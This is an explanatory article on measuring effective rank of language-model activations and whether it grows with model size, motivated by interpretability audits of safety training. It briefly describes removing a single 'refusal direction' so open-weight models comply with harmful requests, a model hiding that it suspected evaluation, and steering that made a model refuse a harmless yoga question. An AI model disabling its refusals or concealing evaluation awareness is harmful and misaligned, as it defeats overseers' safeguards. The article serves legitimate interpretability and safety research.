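# Effective rank, model scale and the interpretability of safety behaviour in language models

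## What is the residual stream, and what is conjectured about its rank?

The residual stream is the vector that holds the working state of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, at each position in a text. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Many properties of a text, and some model behaviours such as refusing a harmful request, correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Effective rank is any of several measures of how many directions a set of vectors uses appreciably. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, predicted that the changes safety training makes to these vectors will have a higher effective rank and be harder to interpret in larger models and with more varied training data.

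### How layers build up the stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier positions to the stream, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, adds an output computed from the updated vector. If x is the vector at some position when a layer begins, the layer computes y = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it) and passes on y + MLP(y). After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

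At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It computes nothing itself, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The paper also notes that the coordinates have no special standing, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the stream rather than trying to interpret its coordinates one by one.

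The number of coordinates in the residual stream is the model's width, d. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a width of 4,096 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 8,192 for the one with 70 billion and 16,384 for the one with 405 billion. The largest model has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest but only four times the width. Many neurons share these coordinates. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so halfway through a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues count a hundred neurons in the earlier layers for every coordinate.

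### Feature directions

A feature direction is a direction in activation space, and a vector's position along it shows how strongly some property is present. An activation is any vector the network computes on the way to its output, and here it always means a residual stream vector. The standard example of a feature direction comes from word embeddings (recalled in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and that shared step is a gender direction.

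To read a property off a vector, one multiplies each coordinate of the vector by the matching coordinate of the property's direction and adds the products. Suppose the gender direction in a two-coordinate space were (0.6, 0.8), so that the score depended on both coordinates. The vector (1, 2) would then score 2.2 and (2, −1) would score 0.4.

The idea that networks represent features in this way is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, on which all features are directions, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form is false, because several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Much evidence supports the weak form, but each result covers particular features in particular models. For example, the survey describes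 a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello that represents pieces linearly by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear readouts recovered this with 99% accuracy, but they recovered whether a piece was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy.

The additive architecture does not settle the matter either, because attention and MLPs are nonlinear functions of their inputs. Evidence for any particular direction has to come from experiments.

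There are two common ways to find a direction. The simpler is to take a difference of means. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, and kept the candidate that worked best on a further set of prompts as the refusal direction. The other way is to train a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weight per coordinate from labelled examples, and use its weights as the direction.

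Either method can find a direction from which an observer can read a property but which the model does not use. Two interventions test whether the model uses it. Ablation removes the direction to test whether a behaviour needs it, replacing each activation x with x − (r·x)r, where r is the direction scaled to length one. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations to test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, models complied with harmful requests. Adding the direction made one model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

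### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more if they may overlap slightly. In superposition, a network uses such overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because a strong signal along one direction looks like a weak signal along its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that they use superposition despite the interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored in opposite directions on a single line. A readout that keeps only the positive part recovers each feature correctly unless both occur at once. If each occurs independently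 in 1% of inputs, this readout explains about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the network has stored well.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that separates such overlapping features by learning to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction and its own activation, which varies with the input and is usually zero. The SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each latent stands for. The best-known latent, from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and raising its activation makes the model write about the bridge. Latents are only estimates of the network's features, and Shi and colleagues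 warn that an SAE can score well while splitting one feature across several latents, so counting latents does not give the number of features.

### The conjecture

Safety training is part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation.

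- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, which in supervised safety fine-tuning include refusals of harmful requests.
- Preference optimisation trains it to favour the better of two answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, does so straight from the pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.
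- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model a reward only when a check confirms that its answer is correct, as in mathematics.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied them in that order to Llama 3.1 models. Pan and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and DPO, in separate runs, to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

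The conjecture appears in their discussion section. They note that their own training data served one purpose, whereas practical alignment data is more diverse and aims at more than refusal. For larger models and more complex data, they write, "we expect the effective rank of the residual space will also increase", which would add possible feature directions and make them harder to interpret. They think their method would still apply, and suggest analysing the fine-tuning in smaller intervals or grouping the samples by domain. This is an expectation rather than a finding, and the passage gives no rate of growth or measure of data complexity.

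The conjecture also combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. More varied data might raise the rank even if a larger model trained on the same data did not. A higher rank would also not necessarily mean more features that a person could name. Pan and colleagues offer a proof that each direction in their space contributes to the training objective, but they say this does not guarantee that the direction has a meaning humans can interpret.

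The "residual space" in the quotation is short for the safety residual space, which is the span of the activation changes that safety fine-tuning causes, not the residual stream itself. To find it, Pan and colleagues take the stream's vector x at the first token of the reply in the original model, and the corresponding vector in the fine-tuned model. They fit the matrix W and the offset b for which Wx + b best predicts the second vector from the first. The matrix W − I, where I is the identity matrix, describes the change, and the conjecture is about its effective rank. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, W would equal I and the safety residual space would be empty, but the residual stream would be unchanged. Abilities the model already had, such as recognising toxic content, can also be missing from the space, because training did not need to add them.

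### Four things that "more directions" can mean

A claim that larger models have "more directions" may be about any of four quantities.

| Quantity | What one counts | Can it exceed the width? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of all activations | Directions that the stream uses appreciably over a broad sample of text | No |
| Rank of the safety-training shift | Directions along which fine-tuning changed the activations | No |
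| Number of directions that control a behaviour | Independent directions whose ablation or steering changes the behaviour | No |
| Number of stored features | Properties that the stream represents | Yes, through superposition |

A toy model shows that the rank of the activations can differ from the rank of the shift caused by safety training. Suppose a residual stream has three coordinates, which record how harmful a request is, how formal its wording is, and how close the model is to refusing. If all three vary independently across many requests, the activations have rank three. Safety training then adds the first coordinate to the third, so that harmful requests push the model towards refusal. This changes only the third coordinate, so the shift has rank one. If the stream also had three independent coordinates for the topic of the request, the activations would have rank six, but the same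 safety training would still produce a shift of rank one.

Suppose next that the training data also rewards matching the user's tone, and that training doubles the formality coordinate. The shift now has rank two, but refusal still depends only on the third coordinate, so one direction controls it.

The number of stored features can grow without any increase in dimension. Shi and colleagues fit three features instead of two into a plane by placing them 120 degrees apart, and the rank is still at most two. A readout that discards negative values recovers any one feature exactly if it occurs alone, but if all three occur at equal strength, they cancel to zero.

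The conjecture is about the second row of the table. Evidence about the other rows is relevant to it only with a further argument, and much of the published evidence on model scale is about the first or last row.

### Why it matters for checking safety

Developers judge a model's safety largely by reading what it writes, including its written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team expects this to catch less in future, because models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The alternative is to inspect activations, which has already proved useful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues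 (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system to translate activations into text and used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases in which the model thought it was being evaluated but did not say so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that safety increasingly depends on such audits, as well as on monitoring models in use and investigating incidents.

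How much work this kind of inspection takes depends on which quantity grows. If safety training moves activations along one direction, an auditor can label, test and monitor that direction. If it moves them along a hundred, the auditor must label and test each one, and a monitor trained on the largest may miss a failure that involves the others. A rise in the rank of all activations would add little to this work if the safety shift stayed the same. If more directions controlled refusal, monitoring would be harder, but refusal might also be harder to remove. At present, anyone with the weights of an open model can largely disable refusal by using Arditi and colleagues' method to edit out a single direction.

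## How is effective rank measured?

Researchers measure effective rank by calculating how much a set of vectors varies along each of many perpendicular directions, then reducing those variances to one number. Del Giudice (2020) describes this number as an equivalent number of dimensions, meaning how many directions of equal variance would be equivalent to the actual directions, whose variances are unequal. Several formulas fit this description. Their results can differ by a factor of twenty on the same data, and the result of one formula can rise from one model to the next while the result of a different formula falls.

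### From activations to a spectrum

Suppose a researcher runs a model on some text and records the residual stream at one layer for n tokens. The recorded vectors form the rows of an n × d matrix X, where d is the model's width. Calculating effective rank from X usually takes three steps.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the mean vector from every row.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = XᵀX/(n − 1), a d-by-d table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together.
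3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of C. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction. Sorted from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues form the spectrum.

Many papers skip the covariance matrix and compute the singular values σ of X directly. For centred data, these give the same information as the covariance eigenvalues λ, since λ = σ²/(n − 1). Each eigenvalue is a variance, so each singular value is proportional to a standard deviation.

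The vectors (12, 1), (8, 1), (10, 2) and (10, 0) illustrate why centring matters. Their mean is (10, 1), and subtracting it gives (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with 80% of the variance along the first coordinate and 20% along the second. Without centring, a single direction that points almost exactly at the mean accounts for 99.5% of the total sum of squares, and the data look one-dimensional. Language models' activations have large means, according to *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026). The paper found that centring can even reverse whether rank seems to rise or fall as a model deteriorates, yet the choice is rarely documented in implementations.

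### Five ways to summarise a spectrum

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. It is little use here because noise and rounding errors give every direction some tiny variance. The alternatives below discount small variances to different degrees. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the eigenvalues' shares of the total variance.

- Threshold rank is the smallest k for which p₁ + … + pₖ reaches a chosen share, such as 90%.
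- Entropy rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of the shares.
- The participation ratio is (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², which equals 1 / Σ pᵢ².
- Stable rank is Σ σᵢ² / σ₁², which equals 1 / p₁.
- The power-law exponent is the α for which the i-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to i^(−α).

If k directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, then entropy rank, participation ratio and stable rank all equal k. They differ when the shares are unequal. The participation ratio squares each share, so a direction with 1% of the variance adds only 0.0001 to the sum. Stable rank is 1 / p₁, where p₁ is the largest share. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), which calls this quantity "EffRank", proves that it lies between the square root of the participation ratio and the participation ratio itself.

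Roy and Vetterli proposed entropy rank in *The Effective Rank* (2007). They proved that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero values are equal. Stable rank has the same bounds, as *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) notes, but it lacks other properties one might expect of a rank. For example, *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) points out that adding one covariance matrix to another can lower the stable rank, although it can never lower the ordinary rank. Three directions with a variance of 1 each have a stable rank, participation ratio and entropy rank of 3. Adding a variance of 9 to one direction lowers these to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 respectively, even though all three directions remain. Training that adds variation to a model's activations could therefore lower their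 effective rank.

Threshold rank is easy to explain but depends on the cutoff. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports how many components are needed to explain 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance, while *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) uses 99%.

The power-law exponent, α, is the rate at which the eigenvalues decay, not a count of dimensions. If α is 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and if α is 2 it is a hundredth, so a smaller exponent means that the data use more directions. Because the exponent does not depend on the number of dimensions, it can separate a change in the spectrum's shape from a change in the number of eigenvalues. For example, if α stays at 1 while the width goes from 1,000 to 4,000, the entropy rank rises from about 180 to about 425 and the participation ratio from 34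 to 48, though both become a smaller fraction of the width. If α is 2, the entropy rank stays at about 5 however wide the model is.

### A worked example

In a spectrum with one eigenvalue of 50 and fifty eigenvalues of 1, the total variance is 100, so the largest direction has half the variance and each of the others has 1%. Stable rank is 100/50 = 2. The participation ratio is 100² / (50² + 50) = 3.9. Entropy rank is 14.1, and threshold rank at 90% is 41, because the large direction and forty small ones add up to 90. The table compares this spectrum with two others that have the same total variance.

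| Measure | One of 50, fifty of 1 | One of 50, one hundred of 0.5 | One of 60, four hundred of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Participation ratio | 3.92 | 3.96 | 2.8 |
| Entropy rank over eigenvalues | 14.1 | 20 | 21.5 |
| Entropy rank over singular values | 45 | 89 | 353 |
| Threshold rank at 90% | 41 | 81 | 301 |

From the first spectrum to the second, each small direction splits into two, each with half the variance. Entropy rank over eigenvalues rises by 40% and threshold rank doubles, while the participation ratio barely changes. In the third spectrum, the large direction has grown and the tail is longer and thinner. The participation ratio falls by more than a quarter while an entropy rank rises, so someone who reported only one of them could conclude that rank had fallen or risen, depending on which they chose.

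The same difference appears in real networks. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) widened the MLPs of small models. The entropy rank of the activations inside the MLPs grew almost in proportion to the width, while the participation ratio grew much more slowly.

The table has two rows for entropy rank because some papers compute the shares from singular values and others from eigenvalues. Roy and Vetterli's formula takes the singular values of a matrix. For the activations X these are the σᵢ, and for the covariance matrix they are the λᵢ, which are proportional to the squares of the σᵢ. In the first spectrum, the largest eigenvalue is 50 times each of the others, but the largest singular value is only about 7 times each of the others, so the tail counts for much more when the formula uses singular values. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*,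 apply the formula to the singular values to judge image models without labelled data. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, also call their measure RankMe but apply the formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Two papers can therefore report RankMe values for the same activations that differ several-fold.

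The gap between the eigenvalue and singular-value versions of entropy rank is extreme in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*. At an intermediate layer of a healthy model with a width of 1,024, the eigenvalue version is 1.06, so close to its minimum of 1 that it can barely fall if the model deteriorates. The singular-value version does have room to fall. The participation ratio also has two versions. Most papers compute it from eigenvalues, but Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, give a formula that uses singular values, which would change the 3.9 in the table to 33.

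### What else moves the number

Even with a fixed formula, effective rank depends on which activations go into the matrix and how many there are. A set of n vectors spans at most n directions, or n − 1 after centring, so a batch of 512 tokens could not show an effective rank above 512, whatever the model's width. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes entropy rank separately for each batch of text and averages the results, so the number of tokens in a batch caps the average.

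Small samples also cause an underestimate well below that ceiling. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the participation ratio:

1/measured ≈ 1/samples + 1/coordinates + 1/true

The rule assumes that the data are centred, the vectors have similar lengths, and all three quantities on the right are large. If there are enough coordinates to make their term negligible, a true participation ratio of 100 would be measured as about 50 with 100 samples and about 91 with 1,000. This bias can make differences between models look smaller than they are. With 1,000 samples per model, true values of 100 and 1,000 would be measured as about 91 and 500, so a tenfold difference would look five- or sixfold.

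The bias arises because the usual estimate multiplies some activations by themselves. Chun and colleagues remove most of it by averaging only over products of distinct samples and coordinates. They tested this on a Llama 3 model with a few hundred sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low, while the corrected one stayed close to its full-sample value. Large samples also solve the problem. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used 10 million activation vectors and repeated one measurement on five separate samples, finding an average entropy rank of 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4.

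Effective rank depends on both the model and the text it is run on, and taking a larger sample of uniform text does not make it more varied. At the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues measured an entropy rank, calculated from singular values, of 2,000 on computer code and 3,140 on Chinese text. A study that compares models of different sizes therefore needs to run them on the same text.

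Measured effective rank also depends on token position and layer, and the two interact. Chun and colleagues used the last token of each sentence and found that the participation ratio rises towards the middle layers and then falls. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used all the tokens of a text and found that the entropy of the spectrum collapses in the middle layers. In the middle layers of many models, the marker that opens a text acquires an activation vector a thousand or more times as long as usual. This probably explains the difference, because only the all-token measurement includes that vector.

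Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one such vector is enough to make the effective rank low, because the largest squared singular value of the uncentred matrix is at least the vector's squared length. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens with vectors of length 1 and one token with a vector of length 100. The long vector's squared length is 10,000 and the others' add up to 1,000, so a single direction holds at least 91% of the total. Stable rank cannot exceed 1.1, even if the other thousand vectors point in different directions. Centring changes this little, because one vector in a thousand has little effect on the mean. To confirm the cause, the researchers removed what the first MLP of Llama 3 8B adds to the opening marker. The marker's vector then stayed at an ordinary length, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

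Researchers deal with these outliers in different ways, which makes their results harder to compare. Wang and colleagues leave out vectors whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* rescales every token's vector to the same length, which raises the entropy rank over eigenvalues from 1.06 to 309. But rescaling discards any information in the lengths, so the two figures describe different data.

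### Intrinsic dimension

All the measures so far are linear, meaning that they count straight directions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the data lie. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates each point on it, but it takes up two linear dimensions. A curve that winds through a space can have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear dimension of 100.

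The usual estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applies it to transformers. TwoNN assumes that points are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood. The probability that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is then μ^(−D), where D is the intrinsic dimension. For μ = 2, this probability is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a plane and about 1/1000 in ten dimensions. The estimator finds the D that best fits the observed distance ratios.

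The two kinds of measure produce very different values for language models. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension was around 10, while threshold rank at 99% was around 1,000. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension peaked at 19 to 22 in six models, or 1–3% of their widths.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues also found that, by the end of training, intrinsic dimension reflected the variety of meaningful word combinations, while threshold rank reflected the variety of word strings, whether or not they meant anything. They generated sentences from a template with twelve slots for words, and reduced the variety by tying together the choices in neighbouring slots. They also shuffled the words of each sentence, which destroyed its meaning but kept the vocabulary. In the same study, the participation ratio was lower than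 the intrinsic dimension. This should be impossible for a true linear dimension, since a flat space must have at least as many dimensions as any surface it contains. The participation ratio had captured only 60–80% of the variance, and the authors declined to interpret it.

Noise scatters points off the surface in every direction, which can distort nearest-neighbour estimates. Chun and colleagues found that it can make TwoNN greatly overestimate the dimension. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't prove that a model will be easy to inspect, because linear probes, ablation and steering all work with straight directions, and a ten-dimensional surface can bend through a thousand of them. Pan and colleagues' prediction concerns a linear rank, so it could still be true if intrinsic dimension stayed constant as models grew.

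### Which directions affect the output?

Every measure above is based on how the data are spread, which is an unreliable guide to importance. One problem is that effective rank ignores overall size. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves it unchanged, so a tiny change scattered over many directions gets a higher effective rank than a large change along one. For example, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics and converted the answers into vectors. Within each model, answers about time had the smallest total variance of any topic, but they were among the most diverse by participation ratio and effective rank because their small variation was spread over many directions.

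High variance along a direction also does not show that the model depends on it. Li and colleagues deleted the ten directions of highest variance from models' final-layer activations and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%, and when they kept the top fifty, it was 30.8%. Five other models showed the same pattern. A measure that is sensitive mainly to the largest directions, such as the participation ratio, can therefore miss most of the directions a model depends on.

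One remedy is to set the threshold by performance instead of variance. Wang and colleagues restored the directions of Llama 3.1 8B's activations in order of variance until the model regained 99% of the predictive accuracy it lost with all of them removed. This took 96.9% of the directions for the residual stream, but only 39.1% for the outputs of the attention block.

A more direct approach is to measure each direction's effect on the output instead of its variance. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, do this with the Jacobian J, a table of how much each next-token score changes when each coordinate of the residual stream changes slightly. For a direction v of length one, the squared length of Jv measures the effect of a small step along v. If Jv is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the scores, and Sarkar and Deka call the direction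 causally inert. They average JᵀJ over many inputs, which gives a d-by-d matrix like the covariance matrix, except that its eigenvalues are squared effects instead of variances. Causal dimensionality, or causal rank, is the entropy rank of those eigenvalues and cannot exceed the width.

For example, suppose a model has two coordinates. The first varies widely but has no effect on later layers, while the second varies very little but determines the output. The covariance matrix and the averaged JᵀJ both have an effective rank of about 1, but the dominant direction is the first coordinate for the covariance matrix and the second for JᵀJ.

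Causal rank also has limits. It describes the effect of small steps, whereas ablation and steering often make large ones. It also covers the whole output over a chosen range of texts. A direction that matters only when a model refuses a request would contribute little to an average over ordinary text, so the causal rank of a layer is not the number of directions that control refusal. Calculating causal rank exactly also takes a lot of compute. Gemma 2 2B, which has a width of 2,304, would need about 2,300 backward passes for every input, so Sarkar and Deka estimate it from the effects of sparse autoencoder latents.

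## Does effective rank grow with model size?

Effective rank grows with model size by some measures and not by others. In most of the models researchers have tested, entropy rank over singular values is about 90% of the residual stream's width, so wider models have a higher rank. The participation ratio, which depends mainly on the largest directions, is usually below 100 and does not tend to rise with width. The two results are compatible if extra width mostly adds directions with little variance. Both measures describe a model's activations as a whole, not the shift that safety training causes.

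### Entropy rank keeps pace with width

Wang and colleagues collected the largest samples, with 10 million activation vectors at each of several points in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. After centring, entropy rank over singular values was around 90% of the width for the residual stream and MLP outputs, but only around 60% for attention outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a width of 4,096, the residual stream's entropy rank was 3,664 at layer 7, 3,611 at layer 15 and 3,634 at layer 23. The attention outputs at those layers had entropy ranks of 2,351, 2,506 and 2,654.

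An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel, and a single matrix combines their results and writes them into the stream. Wang and colleagues traced much of the attention output's lower rank to this matrix, which shrinks the variation along many directions. A likely reason is that the heads write into overlapping parts of the stream. The stream can still have a high rank because it also contains the embedding and everything the MLPs have added.

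If the 90% figure holds at every size, entropy rank grows in proportion to width. Two models from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, fit this pattern. Pythia-160M has a width of 768, and Wang and colleagues measured an entropy rank of 662 at its middle layer, or 86% of the width. Pythia-2.8B has a width of 2,560 and an entropy rank of 2,327, or 91%. Its width is 3.3 times that of the smaller model, and its entropy rank is 3.5 times as high.

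But the fraction varies with the model and the text. Qwen3-4B has the same width as Pythia-2.8B, but on the same collection of text its residual stream had an entropy rank of only 990, or 39% of the width. Less varied text also lowers the fraction, as it did for Qwen3-8B on computer code. The rank can't exceed the width, and many models come close to that limit on broad text, but a wider model can have a lower rank than a narrower one.

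Even if effective rank were proportional to width, it would grow much more slowly than the number of parameters. If entropy rank were 90% of the width, it would rise from about 3,700 in the smallest Llama 3 model to about 14,700 in the largest. These figures are extrapolations, because Wang and colleagues measured no model larger than Gemma 2 9B.

### The participation ratio stays flat on structured prompts

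Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested 18 much larger models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters and widths from 2,880 to 8,192, and found that effective rank did not grow with width. The model with the most parameters, GPT-OSS 120B, is one of the two narrowest. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. Adding MLPs to a layer adds parameters without making the model wider.

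The main prompt set was 14 short questions on arithmetic, logic, facts and language, each in 16 wordings. Every question had a one-token answer, such as "Yes" or "B". Guda recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, which gave 224 vectors per layer. He also divided the stream into parts.

1. The prediction direction is the direction that raises the score of the token the model is about to predict. Guda removed each vector's component along it.
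2. The leading block consists of the directions along which the remaining vectors vary most from prompt to prompt. Guda set the number of these directions to the participation ratio of everything left after the first step.
3. The intermediate block is the result of removing the leading block and repeating the second step.
4. The remainder is everything else, and it spans thousands of dimensions.

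Guda describes the leading and intermediate blocks as the part of the stream nearest to the prediction, meaning nearest in the order of steps rather than in angle. On these prompts, the main directions of variance are about 84 degrees from the prediction direction, almost perpendicular to it.

Across the ten instruction-tuned models, the participation ratio averaged 4.0 for the leading block and 10.5 for the intermediate block, and ranged from 33 to 65 for the remainder. The leading block's small size is informative about the whole stream because it depends on the participation ratio of everything except the prediction direction. A few directions account for most of the variance between these prompts.

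The table compares the smaller and larger model in each of four families. GPT-OSS has the narrowest models in the study, and Llama 70B and Qwen 72B are the widest. All figures except the widths are participation ratios, averaged over five depths in the network.

| Family and parameters | Width | Leading block, short questions | Remainder, short questions | Leading block, story openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
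| GPT-OSS, 20B → 120B | 2,880 → 2,880 | 2.3 → 3.2 | 48.2 → 64.7 | 17.5 → 17.4 |
| Gemma, 9B → 27B | 3,584 → 4,608 | 4.7 → 3.8 | 34.0 → 33.0 | 9.3 → 5.9 |
| Llama, 8B → 70B | 4,096 → 8,192 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 40.0 → 36.0 | 9.3 → 10.7 |
| Qwen, 14B → 72B | 5,120 → 8,192 | 3.7 → 4.3 | 45.7 → 42.5 | 14.3 → 12.8 |

The larger Llama model is twice as wide as the smaller one, but the participation ratio of its remainder is slightly lower. GPT-OSS 120B has the largest remainder, though it is barely a third as wide as Llama 70B. The leading block correlates only weakly with width (r = 0.27), and chance could easily produce a correlation of that size. In the eight base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the leading block ranged from 2.9 to 7.2 and did not grow consistently with model size within families.

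The choice of prompts mattered far more than the choice of model. The last column of the table comes from 96 story openings that the models had to continue, which vary much more than the short questions. On these, the leading block averaged 13.6, more than three times its size on the short questions, and ranged from 5.9 in Gemma 27B to 23.4 in Mixtral 8×7B, another mixture-of-experts model. Guda concludes that a wider model has more dimensions available but no more active directions.

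### Wider MLPs mostly gain small directions

Jha and Reagen's experiments show more directly what extra width adds, though in the MLP rather than the residual stream. An MLP expands the stream's vector into a longer list of numbers, called its hidden activations, then maps that list back to the width of the stream. Jha and Reagen trained Llama-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters from scratch, each at eight hidden widths ranging from one to eight times the width of its residual stream.

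They then fitted a power law, in which rank is proportional to width raised to some exponent. Doubling the width doubles the rank if the exponent is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if the exponent is 0.5. The table gives the ranks at the smallest and largest hidden widths, with entropy rank computed over eigenvalues.

| Model | Entropy rank | Exponent | Participation ratio | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
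| 70M | 112 → 975 | 0.87 | 11 → 46 | 0.44 |
| 130M | 135 → 1,257 | 1.07 | 14 → 53 | 0.60 |
| 250M | 221 → 1,777 | 0.87 | 20 → 80 | 0.41 |

Jha and Reagen interpret the gap between the exponents as "tail-first growth", in which widening an MLP mainly adds directions with little variance, while the small number of dominant directions grows slowly.

The exponents for the participation ratio are very uncertain, more so than those for entropy rank. In the 250M model, the participation ratio was 65 when the hidden width was twice the stream's width, 23 at six times and 80 at eight times. For the 70M and 250M models, the margin of error on the exponent is larger than the exponent, so the data are consistent with no growth.

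The entropy-rank exponents also depend on where a transformer rescales its activations. Most current models do this before each block. When Jha and Reagen moved the rescaling to after each block, the exponents fell to 0.71 in the 70M model and 0.82 in the 130M model. The same change made training unstable in the 250M model. When that model's MLP was 2.67 times as wide as the stream, nearly all the variance collapsed into one or two directions, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 27 to over 1,400. Normalising the MLP's weights prevented the collapse.

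These exponents don't establish a law for the residual stream, because its width stayed fixed at 512 or 768 throughout the experiment and only the hidden layer of the MLPs grew. In the widest 250M model, the hidden activations had an entropy rank of 1,777, more than twice the stream's width, so the MLP could not pass all of those directions on to the stream. The models are also tiny by current standards.

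### Why the results differ

Wang and colleagues found effective ranks in the thousands that rise with model width, while Guda found ranks in the tens that do not. The studies differ in how they measure rank, what data they use and how many samples they take, and each difference tends to widen the gap between their results.

The choice of measure alone can create a large gap in effective rank. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue of a stream of width 4,096 is proportional to i^(−0.7), a fairly slow decline. The entropy rank over singular values is then about 3,700, or 90% of the width, while the participation ratio is about 470. If the width doubles and the eigenvalues follow the same power law, the entropy rank doubles, but the participation ratio rises only about 1.5-fold, to about 730.

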